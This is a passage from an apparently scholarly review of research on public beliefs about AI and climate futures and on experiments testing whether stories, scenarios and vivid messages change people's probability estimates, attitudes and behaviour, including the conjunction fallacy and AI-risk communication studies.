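Boschetti and colleagues surveyed one country in one month, and recent research on AI gives good reason not to generalise from their results. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) analysed a November 2023 survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, using latent class analysis to group people who gave similar answers. The largest group, 37.5 percent, expected companies to profit from AI while workers lost jobs and consumers paid more for worse products. Another 33.5 percent expected AI to make workers better at their jobs and improve products.

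In the United States, members of the pessimistic class were more likely than members of the optimistic class to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, whereas in Canada they were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party in 2021. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, American Democrats were more worried than Republicans. These results suggest that party is an unstable substitute for worldview, although the two surveys asked different questions and so do not prove that the parties' supporters changed places.

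The choice of question also matters. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports bipartisan concern about AI's effect on jobs. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 and found that their expectations varied mainly with education and gender, and less with party.

The broadest evidence comes from the World Values Survey. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed the survey's provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries. About 57 percent of those who gave an opinion judged AI good for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The share who judged AI good for humanity ranged from 49 percent among "religious social traditionalists" to 62 percent among "secular private-choice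 individualists". The profiles accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variance in opinion.

The belief that science and technology make the world better was the best predictor of whether people judged AI favourably. In nine of the eleven profiles, people one standard deviation higher on this belief were between 4.7 and 16.6 percentage points more likely to do so. This is a large effect, but AI is itself a technology, so the two questions are closely related. The pattern did not hold in the group containing Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, where the association was slightly negative and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Yet this group had the highest share of favourable judgements of the three country groups.

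Research on climate also suggests that particular beliefs and identities are useful predictors. *Machine learning identifies key individual and nation-level factors predicting climate-relevant beliefs* compares 19 predictors of four outcomes. Seeing oneself as an environmentalist and trusting climate science were two of only four predictors that had consistent effects on all the outcomes. But the outcomes were present beliefs and behaviour, so we can learn little from them about which climate future people expect.

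### Worry, values and missing questions

Some survey results that seem to support cultural theory have simpler explanations. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, divided 5,255 American adults into four classes, from "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5 percent) to "Extreme Alarm" (29.1 percent). The more people worried about AI, the more serious they considered local driving hazards such as speeding. Rafe and colleagues interpret this as evidence that worldviews organise people's fears, but they did not measure worldview directly. Some people may just worry more than others, or give higher ratings to every problem on a list. Cultural theory predicts that people with different worldviews worry about different things, as in the Australian split between social and ecological crisis.

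People can also disagree about the future without disagreeing about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a technology podcast. Guests who disagreed about whether AI threatens human survival differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Podcast guests are hardly typical of the public, and they often left their values unstated, which makes values harder to detect. The results count against explaining the disagreement by values alone, but worldview could still explain it, because a worldview includes beliefs about how the world works as well as about what matters.

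Respondents can also express only the expectations that researchers think to ask about. The Australian list contains no statement about God ending the world. *End of world beliefs are common*, a study led by the psychologist Matthew Billet, suggests this omission could be serious in some countries. Nearly a third of its 1,409 American respondents believed the world would end in their lifetime. The team recruited from six religious groupings, including the nonreligious, so the share in the general population could differ.

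Each respondent also read about one of five kinds of global risk, such as environmental or technological risk. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that those who thought humans would cause the end of the world saw these risks as more severe. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures against them, such as martial law. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for political conservatism and religious fundamentalism. But people who thought the end would be good were more willing to support extreme action, which puzzled the researchers.

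### Which comes first

A correlation cannot show whether worldview shapes expectation or the reverse. An egalitarian may expect rivers to fail because she already distrusts big business, or she may distrust big business because she has watched a river fail. Age, occupation or a favourite newspaper could also influence both. Researchers can statistically control for such factors only if they have measured them.

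The order of the Australian questionnaire may also have affected people's answers about their worldviews. Both versions put the predictions first, so respondents had just considered dozens of statements about crime, pollution and war when they said how much they valued equality or authority. The researchers could have checked for this effect by putting the worldview questions first for half the respondents.

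Researchers cannot randomly assign people a lifelong worldview, so they cannot test its effects by experiment as they can with stories about the future. They could learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly over several years. If people's worldviews usually changed before their expectations did, that would support cultural theory's account, though something else could still be causing both changes.

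## Experiments on whether a story makes a future seem more likely

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on whether a story makes an event seem more likely. In the simplest design, one group estimates how likely the event is, and another does so after reading or imagining how it could happen. Researchers can also check the answers against probability theory, which says that a story can't be more likely than any one of the events in it.

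### The conjunction rule

Under the conjunction rule, two things can never be more likely to happen together than either of them is to happen at all. Suppose the imaginary town could lose both its river and its largest employer. Every future in which both disappear is also a future in which the river disappears. Adding the employer's departure to a story about the river can therefore lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. In symbols,

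P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Since P(B given A) is at most 1, P(A and B) is at most P(A). This holds whether or not the two events influence each other.

The probability of a story falls quickly as steps are added. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, chance of happening. For the whole story to have a 90 percent chance, each step would need a chance of about 99 percent.

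The other 65 percent is split among ten ways the story can go wrong, none of which looks likely. The chance that the first step fails is 10 percent, and the chance that nine steps succeed and the tenth fails is only about 4 percent. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, warn that people who judge probabilities by constructing scenarios will tend to overestimate the chance that a careful plan succeeds. Such a plan succeeds through a series of likely steps but can fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

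The 35 percent figure applies only to that exact sequence. Its ending may be much more likely, because other events could lead to it. The same applies to a long scenario such as *AI 2027*, a detailed account of how advanced AI might arrive. Even if the conjunction rule shows that the exact sequence of events is improbable, it doesn't show that the outcome is improbable.

### The forecasting problems of 1982

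Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people would judge an event more likely when it came with a cause, contrary to the conjunction rule. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though far fewer possible floods fit the earthquake version.

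That July, the two psychologists gave similar problems to 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. As before, each person saw only one version of a problem.

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who estimated | Event alone | Cause and event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
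| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations completely | A Soviet invasion of Poland | Congress participants | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 percent | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Congress participants | 0.22% | 0.36% |

These estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the influence of a few very high answers. All three differences were statistically significant.

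Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause occurs than how likely both are to occur. Suppose a three-year drought has a 5 percent chance of happening and would have a 60 percent chance of emptying the town's river. The chance of both is 0.05 × 0.60 = 3 percent. A councillor who starts from 60 percent and adjusts downwards may stop well above 3 percent.

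Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, 171 students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation by probability. For half of them, one possibility was that he had killed an employee, while for the rest it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". With the motive included, 50 percent ranked the killing as more probable than his being a drug addict, compared with 23 percent without it.

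From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman conclude that mentioning a cause tends to raise estimates of an event's probability when the cause explains the event well, seems fairly likely and is not obvious. They suspect that the price rise had less effect than the invasion of Poland because people who imagine a collapse in oil consumption already think of high prices. If they are right, scenario writers can best make an event seem likely by giving it a plausible cause that readers would not have thought of.

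These results are easy to exaggerate. The invasion story more than tripled the estimate, but only to 0.47 percent, or less than 1 in 200, so the forecasters who read it were still almost certain that diplomatic relations would continue. Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so we cannot infer from the results how often ordinary scenarios mislead people.

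### Do people mean probability by "probable"?

The most famous of these problems describes Linda, a outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

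Gigerenzer (1991), a critic of this research, calls its findings "so-called biases". Critics have argued that people who give the "wrong" answer may be interpreting the question sensibly. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or well supported. An experimenter who describes Linda in such detail presumably wants people to use the description. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" could reasonably take the shorter option to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

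Tversky and Kahneman tested several of these explanations. In October 1980 they asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg would reach the 1981 Wimbledon final, and to rank four outcomes by likelihood. Most (72 percent) ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set". To check how people understood the statements, the psychologists gave 56 students imaginary set-by-set results and asked which statements each result fitted. Nearly all of the students said that "Borg will lose the first set" fitted a match in which he lost that set, whether he went on to win or lose.

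Another experiment did not use the word "probable". Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the beginning, so it could appear only if the shorter one did too. The longer sequence looked more typical of a mostly green die, and 65 percent of the 125 students who played for real money chose it. The prize gave them a good reason to pick the sequence with the better chance, whatever they thought "probable" meant.

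Expertise did little to prevent errors in judging likelihood. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91 percent ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Sixty of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question said they had not assumed that the patient had only the symptom named.

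Misunderstanding may therefore explain some of the errors, but not all of them. One group ranked statements about Linda by probability and another ranked them by how well she matched the stereotype, and their average rankings had a correlation of 0.98. People who judge probability by resemblance to a stereotype may be making a mistake or using the word "probability" in another sense. In either case, a council deciding how much to spend on flood defences cannot use their answers as probabilities.

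Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages reduces the error considerably. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a health survey of men in British Columbia and estimate how many had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. The table shows the share of students who gave a higher estimate for the combination than for heart attacks alone.

| How the students answered | Without also estimating the men over 55 | After also estimating the men over 55 |
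|---|---|---|
| As a percentage of the men | 65% | 31% |
| As a number out of 100 men | 25% | 11% |

Later research supports the finding that such frequency questions greatly reduce the fallacy, but psychologists disagree about why. Tversky and Kahneman think that imagining 100 individual men helps people see that one group is part of the other. Critics can reply that "how many" leaves less room for misunderstanding than "how probable". Errors would fall under either explanation, so the fall does not show which is correct.

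Planners could use the technique by asking councillors to imagine 100 towns with the same river and population, instead of asking for the probability that drought empties the river. The councillors would then estimate in how many towns the river runs dry for any reason, and in how many it runs dry because of drought. This is harder to do for a single event such as a break between two superpowers. Readers also usually see a scenario on its own, with no simpler version beside it to remind them of the rule.

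### Imagining and explaining an outcome

A story can make an event seem more likely even if it gives no cause for the event. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning.

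Carroll then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season. But imagining a good season had no such effect on predictions of the team's overall record.

In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they imagined, but their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. Carroll therefore attributes the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

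*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes further evidence from experiments by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982). People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it, so the effect extended to behavior.

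If people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine it, struggling to imagine it should make it seem less likely. Sherman and his co-authors found that imagining a disease raised people's perceived chance of catching it when it was easy to picture and lowered it when it was hard to picture. The same may apply to unfamiliar societies. Asking readers to imagine an economy without wages or private property could make it seem less likely if they can't picture daily life there.

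*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, suggests instead that when people imagine or explain an outcome, they temporarily treat it as true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they weigh it, so they become more confident in the outcome at the expense of reasonable alternatives. Koehler argues that any task that requires people to treat a possibility as true is enough to produce this effect. Hirt and Markman similarly conclude from earlier research that merely asking people to think about a specific outcome can make it seem more likely.

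Koehler's account closely fits Dator's workshops, in which participants accept one of four futures as their life before judging how probable it is. We should expect their estimates to be too high, unless the future is so strange that they fail to imagine it. An organiser could check this by asking half the participants for their estimates before the exercise and the other half afterwards. If groups work on different futures, each group may also leave more convinced of its own.

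The general finding seems to have held up. In a more recent paper on explanations, Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently shown that explaining an event increases people's confidence in it. They add that people find simpler explanations more believable, which could favour scenarios with a single chain of causes. Still, a contest between two well-known candidates is much easier to imagine than the world in 2050, and students who make predictions right after an exercise may predict differently a month later.

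### When a higher estimate is justified

A story can also alert people to a cause they had wrongly ignored when judging how likely an event is. For example, if asked how likely a town is to run short of water by 2050, one group might think only of drought and say 10 percent. Another group might first read a story in which a city upstream wins the right to take more of the river, and put the chance of a shortage from that cause at 15 percent.

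Together, these answers break the conjunction rule, because a shortage from any cause must be at least as likely as a shortage from one particular cause. But perhaps only the people who forgot about the city made a mistake. Suppose the 15 percent is correct, and there is another 10 percent chance that drought causes a shortage without the city taking more water. The chance of a shortage is then 25 percent, so anyone who raises their estimate from 10 to 25 percent after reading the story is correcting a mistake.

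The same defence can be made of the 1982 forecasts. The students who considered any flood may have forgotten about earthquakes, or those who read about the earthquake may have overestimated its effects. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both kinds of error. The events of 1983 don't show which group of Istanbul forecasters gave the more accurate estimate. The Soviet Union did not invade Poland, and the superpowers did not suspend relations, but we would expect this whether the true chance was 0.14 percent or 0.47 percent.

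Tversky and Kahneman also accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. In their view, a lawyer who fills gaps in a case with guesses about motive may make it more coherent and convincing, even though each guess can only make the case less probable.

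Researchers can tell learning from fallacy by asking each reader, after the story, to estimate both the chance of a shortage from any cause and the chance of a shortage caused by the upstream city. Readers who have learned about the city should raise the first estimate and keep it at least as high as the second. Readers who give a higher second estimate have made an error, whatever they learned from the story. Tversky and Kahneman did not ask the same people for both estimates in the problems about floods, Poland and oil. In the tennis problem, people saw both statements at once, and most still ranked the more detailed one higher.

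The two groups in Carroll's election experiment presumably had much the same evidence, so their forecasts differed because of what Carroll had asked them to imagine. Discovering a new possibility is not a good explanation here either, because students in 1976 already knew that Carter or Ford might win. Carter did win, but this does not mean that the students who imagined his victory had judged the evidence better.

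Tversky and Kahneman found that less obvious causes have more effect. This fits the defence, since people are likely to have overlooked those causes. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that an unexpected motive makes a better story. Readers may well be learning and making an error at the same time.

### Experiments on plausibility

A detail that lowers a story's probability can justifiably raise its plausibility. An account of the upstream city's legal claim gives readers a reason to think that the town could run short of water, which a bare prediction of a shortage does not. The account may even supply enough evidence to make the shortage "occurrable", the standard that *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* proposes. A shortage caused by the city is still no more probable than a shortage in general, but people who rate the detailed version as more plausible have not committed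 the conjunction fallacy, which is an error about probability.

In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020), Schmidt-Scheele tests key hypotheses about plausibility in an experiment. She analyzes the results quantitatively and qualitatively, and draws up a "conceptual map" of what makes scenarios plausible to their users. She concludes that users' assessments vary with the method behind a scenario. This makes it risky to compare plausibility ratings from different projects. If people find a story from a planning workshop more plausible than a set of assumptions from a computer model, they may be responding to the method as much as to the future described. Researchers could separate the two by presenting the same future in both forms to similar groups.

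Later experiments have also studied the people who write scenarios. Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, gave volunteers high-threat or low-threat versions of short descriptions of organisations, including a university, a zoo and a confectionery company. The volunteers, who included people in Britain and the United Arab Emirates, then worked on parts of the intuitive logics method. Crawford tested their creative thinking, causal reasoning and evaluation, and found that even very small changes in the information could bias people in several ways.

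The information writers happen to start with may therefore slant a story before anyone reads it. But Crawford lists the lack of control conditions as a limitation. Without a neutral description for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the high-threat version made people too gloomy or the low-threat version made them too cheerful. Her experiments also examined how people construct and assess scenarios, so they cannot show whether the finished stories would change an audience's forecasts.

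Participants may distinguish plausibility from probability less clearly than researchers do. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, interprets an experiment on the two words as support for treating plausibility as a combination of likelihood and the strength of the knowledge behind it. If people combine likelihood and knowledge in this way, a higher plausibility rating could mean that a story has made an event seem more likely, or only that readers now understand how it could happen. To tell which, researchers would need to ask for a plausibility rating and a numerical probability separately, and see whether a story can raise one without the other.

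## Experiments on emotion, attitudes and behaviour

People who write scenarios usually want readers not only to revise their expectations but also to care about a future, support a policy or pay for something. Revised expectations may not be enough, since a councillor who comes to think that the town's river will probably run dry by 2050 may still vote against a new reservoir. Many experiments have tested whether stories can have these further effects, mostly with stories about health or prejudice, and a smaller number have used stories about climate change or AI.

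### Stories compared with no message and with other messages

People who read a story about a failing river may end up more worried than people who read nothing, but a report of the same facts could have worried them just as much. To test whether the story form matters, researchers have to give another group the same facts in a different form.

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled experiments that compared a story with a control condition. Receiving a story correlated with beliefs (0.17), attitudes (0.19) and intentions (0.17) that matched its message. The correlation with behaviour was 0.23, but this was based on only 978 people. If the groups are equal in size, a correlation of 0.17 means that the average person who received the story scored about 0.35 standard deviations above the average person in the control group, and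 higher than nearly 64 percent of that group, compared with 50 percent if the story had no effect.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments with films, television series and radio dramas. In 63 comparisons with no message or an unrelated one, the stories moved people an average of 0.24 standard deviations towards the story's message. In 14 comparisons with a non-narrative message containing equivalent information, there was no significant difference on any outcome. For attitudes, the best estimate favoured stories by 0.44 standard deviations, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.54 to 1.43, so the data are compatible with a large advantage or a large disadvantage. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that more people are willing to watch or listen to them.

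Other reviews differ on when stories have an advantage. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025), which examined 30 systematic reviews, found that stories generally did better than other kinds of control message, but that the evidence was mixed when the alternative was statistics. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health communication, found that statistics have more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories on intentions. Another meta-analysis, of 14 studies comparing stories with non-narrative messages, found that stories had an advantage for attitudes and intentions but not for beliefs. A council may therefore do just as well with a good table if it wants residents to believe a population projection, while a story might help more if it wants them to save water.

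These findings may not apply to most scenarios of the future, because people usually read them. Rahmani and colleagues included no written stories, and *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* reports significant effects for audio and video but not for print. Few of the stories in these meta-analyses were about the future. Rahmani and colleagues included an experiment on dystopian films such as *The Hunger Games*, but more than a third of their papers concerned prejudice or stigma. Stories on those topics can introduce viewers to someone from a group that exists today.

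### Bleak futures and letters from 2050

In the Netherlands, researchers tested whether stories set in a bleak future could increase support for nuclear power. They asked 150 people which arguments about nuclear energy would make them willing to pay for it, and built two stories of about 300 words around the most persuasive ones. The stories are set in futures ruined by climate change in one case and dependence on foreign energy in the other. The main characters are a gardener and a teacher.

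Participants played a public goods game, in which each player can keep some money or put it into a shared pot that benefits everyone. The researchers described the pot as taxes for a new nuclear plant that would lower everybody's electricity prices. The 150 people who had read one of two stories contributed 77 percent of their money on average, compared with 65 and 67 percent in two groups of 150 who had read none. The two stories had about the same effect.

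This is one of the few experiments in which a story about the future changed what people did with real money, though the stake was only €1. The groups took part at different times, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to read a story. They ran one control group before the story group and one after it, which makes a general drift in opinion an unlikely explanation. More worryingly, 45 people played the game both before and after reading a story, and their average contribution did not change. The researchers suspect these people remembered their earlier choice, but have no evidence for this. The first control group had seen twelve arguments about nuclear energy in the questionnaire and contributed no more than the second, which had not. But neither group read a factual text that made the same case as the stories, so the experiment cannot show how much the story form added.

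*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports an American experiment that compared stories with plain facts. It gave parents two futures for 2050, one with little climate action, based on the SSP2 scenario, and one with a great deal, based on SSP1. These two scenarios appear most often in Lauer and colleagues' collection. Some parents read a factual report, while others read an AI-generated letter from 2050, written as if by a stranger or by their own child. For the child's letter, parents supplied the child's name, age and location and chose a picture.

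The letters increased empathy with people living in 2050, but support for a package of climate policies was almost the same in all three groups. On a seven-point scale, support was 0.01 points lower after the stranger's letter than after the report, and 0.05 points lower after the child's letter. Participants could also give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. The share who donated was 3 or 4 percentage points higher after the letters, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

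The reason the extra empathy made no difference is unclear. Parents with more empathy supported the policies more strongly, by 0.52 points for each point of empathy. If empathy caused this support, the 0.63-point increase after the stranger's letter should have raised support by about 0.33 points. Either the letter had another effect that cancelled this out, or empathy did not cause the support, perhaps because people who already favour climate policy also think more about future generations. People who read a letter rated the good future as less likely than people who read the report did, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and this may have cancelled out the effect of empathy. The difference suggests that a vivid description can make a future more attractive but less believable, although the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

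Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, the main analysis included only the 1,654 who had opened both futures. If the three groups started at equal size, about 82 percent of the report group met this condition, but only 64 percent of those with a stranger's letter and 59 percent of those with a child's. Random assignment therefore no longer guarantees that the remaining parents were similar across groups. Those who finished the letters were probably more patient or interested than average, and any effect of this should have favoured the letters.

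Beliefs can also change without any effect on behaviour. In *(Un-)scientifically Spun* (Banerjee and Momsen, 2025), 2,346 Americans rated how harmful current levels of carbon dioxide are, from 0 to 100, before and after reading a text of roughly 100 words. The texts are narratives only in a loose sense, because they link facts to a conclusion but have no characters and do not describe life in the future. A text about damage to food chains raised the average rating by 6 points, while one about carbon dioxide helping plants to grow lowered it by 19.

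Participants could then search pages of numbers for particular digits. Each page they solved could earn €3 for a charity that offsets carbon emissions. In every group, between 80 and 84 percent agreed to do this, and on average they solved about four pages out of ten. What the text said about carbon dioxide made no significant difference.

### A day with three scenarios on Palawan

In *Co-created Future Scenarios as a Tool to Communicate Sustainable Development*, Richter, Sumeldan and colleagues (2021) studied an activity closer to a scenario workshop than to reading a short text. The participants were 109 high school students in Taytay, a coastal town on the Philippine island of Palawan. Together with 23 local officials, fishers and others, the researchers had written three stories about a local family 15 years in the future. In the worst case, the reefs are dead and children are malnourished.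 In the best case, the town has restored its mangroves and protected its fish. Under business as usual, illegal fishing and mangrove cutting continue.

The students answered a questionnaire in the morning and then split into three groups. Each group heard and discussed one story (the best case, the worst case or business as usual), spent two hours drawing it, and answered the questionnaire again. On a five-point scale, students' intention to help make their community sustainable rose from 4.21 to 4.53 on average, with increases in the best-case and worst-case groups but not in the business-as-usual group. Hope increased with all three stories, and so did the tendency to consider the future consequences of one's actions. Students also became angrier, but not more worried or afraid.

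Richter and colleagues had no control group that did something else for the day. They argue that the drawing session alone cannot explain their results, because the three groups changed by different amounts. This argument is reasonable for intentions, though the groups also had different rooms and different researchers leading the discussion. It does not hold for hope or for considering consequences, which rose whichever story the students heard, so an enjoyable day of drawing with friends could have had the same effect.

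The measures also overlap. When Richter and colleagues controlled for how much students considered future consequences at the start, the overall rise in intentions disappeared, and they suggest that thinking about consequences explains the rise. But they measured this thinking partly with a statement that the student wants to do more work to help the community in the near future. The statement measuring intentions is the same, with sustainability added, so it is unsurprising that the two are related.

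Richter and colleagues conclude that creative work with scenarios may affect people as much as a significant life event. That claim is far too strong to rest on a questionnaire that students completed the same day, especially since they may have wanted to please the researchers. The more useful finding is that the most realistic story, business as usual, strengthened students' intentions the least, so planners who choose the most plausible scenario may end up with the one least likely to motivate people.

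### Warnings about AI

Some critics argue that stories about AI destroying humanity distract from the harm it already does, such as reproducing social prejudices. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The participants were in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. They saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them considerably more throughout.

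This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, since concern about present harms was already high and had plenty of room to fall. But individuals can easily worry about two things at once, whereas parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not settle how such stories affect funding and regulators' attention. Researchers could study this more directly by asking people to divide a fixed sum between present and future risks.

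Distant dangers may seem unreal, so Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether predicting an earlier date would make people more concerned. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) summarises their experiment, conducted in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and a control group read no forecast. Together, the forecasts made people slightly more concerned about unemployment caused by technology. The earlier dates did not generally produce more concern than the later ones, and no date changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

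UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast raised people's worry about losing jobs by a statistically significant amount. The researchers think this forecast may have seemed more credible than the others. This is plausible, since a forecast for 2026 left less than three years for an enormous change. However, two forecasts can have almost the same effect even if only one effect is statistically significant. To support their explanation, the researchers would need to ask people how credible they found each date.

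Other stories about AI have changed policy preferences. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political statement that predicted either new jobs and higher productivity, or fewer jobs and worse conditions, or a mixture of the two. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the mixed one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

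Each of these statements also promised policies to match its prediction, but Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not. Readers may have responded to the promise rather than the prediction. Battiston and colleagues also had far more participants. Menon and Zhang had about 610 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a change of 4 percentage points.

Stories about a single victim seem to raise concern only slightly more than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read about a risk such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Half of the stories followed one victim, and the others gave statistics on the size of the problem. Both kinds raised concern, but stories about one victim raised it by 0.06 points more. That difference is statistically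 significant but tiny on any ordinary rating scale.

The researchers attribute the whole difference to vividness, because participants rated the stories about one victim as more vivid. (A caption in their post states the opposite, apparently by mistake.) But by their own estimates, vividness accounts for 0.04 of the 0.06 points. Even that is right only if vividness caused concern, and people who were more concerned may instead have remembered the story as more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one about a hypothetical future. So the author of a scenario can use this technique by inventing a victim, but it will probably have little effect.

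Live events may have larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after an hour-long talk and discussion at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave the talk, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin moderated the discussion and raised counterarguments. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies continued largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54.

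The study had no control group, though few people would change their minds about extinction in an hour unprompted. Selection bias is a bigger problem. About 180 people attended the talk, and those who skipped the second survey may have been less impressed. The respondents had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 percent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The result is weak evidence of how the same talk would affect a sceptical audience.

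### Why the results differ

People's initial beliefs limit how far a story can change their views. Banerjee and Momsen split their participants at the median initial rating, which was 70.

| Text about carbon dioxide | Initial rating of 70 or less: before and after | Initial rating above 70: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| It does harm | 42 → 53 | 86 → 86 |
| Inconclusive | 42 → 45 | 86 → 84 |
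| It does good | 41 → 28 | 87 → 63 |

The text about harm had no detectable effect on people who already agreed with it, while the text about benefits had its largest effect on people who disagreed with it. This partly explains why the text about benefits moved the average more, since the average participant was already fairly concerned. Battiston and colleagues likewise found that their pessimistic statement had more effect on people who had been positive about AI.

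Regression to the mean is probably enough to explain the small changes after the inconclusive text, although Banerjee and Momsen suggest that people paid attention to whatever contradicted their views. Any answer is partly a matter of chance, so someone who gives an unusually low or high rating once will tend to give one closer to their average the next time. This would produce the same pattern even if the text had no effect.

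How much people have already heard about a subject can affect their response more than what they believe about it. At Harvard, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the talk. Afterwards, 9 of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the 10 self-described experts did and 2 lowered theirs. The experts had presumably heard the arguments before. Experiments on a familiar subject such as climate change should therefore show smaller effects than experiments on a new one, even if the stories are equally good.

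Which outcome a study measures matters at least as much. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3 percent of the whole sample followed the link and signed. A study that measured only intentions, as the Palawan study did, would have greatly overstated how many people were ready to act. The mixed statement increased demand for government intervention, but both it and the optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points.

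A finding of no effect on behaviour can also mean that the effect was too small to detect. Among Banerjee and Momsen's participants, people whose initial rating was 10 points higher were only about 0.8 percentage points more likely to take on the number task. After reading, people given the text about harm gave ratings 23 points higher than those given the text about benefits. If beliefs affect behaviour as strongly as the initial ratings suggest, that gap would change participation by about 2 percentage points. With fewer than 800 people per text, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether the new beliefs had a weak effect on behaviour or none.

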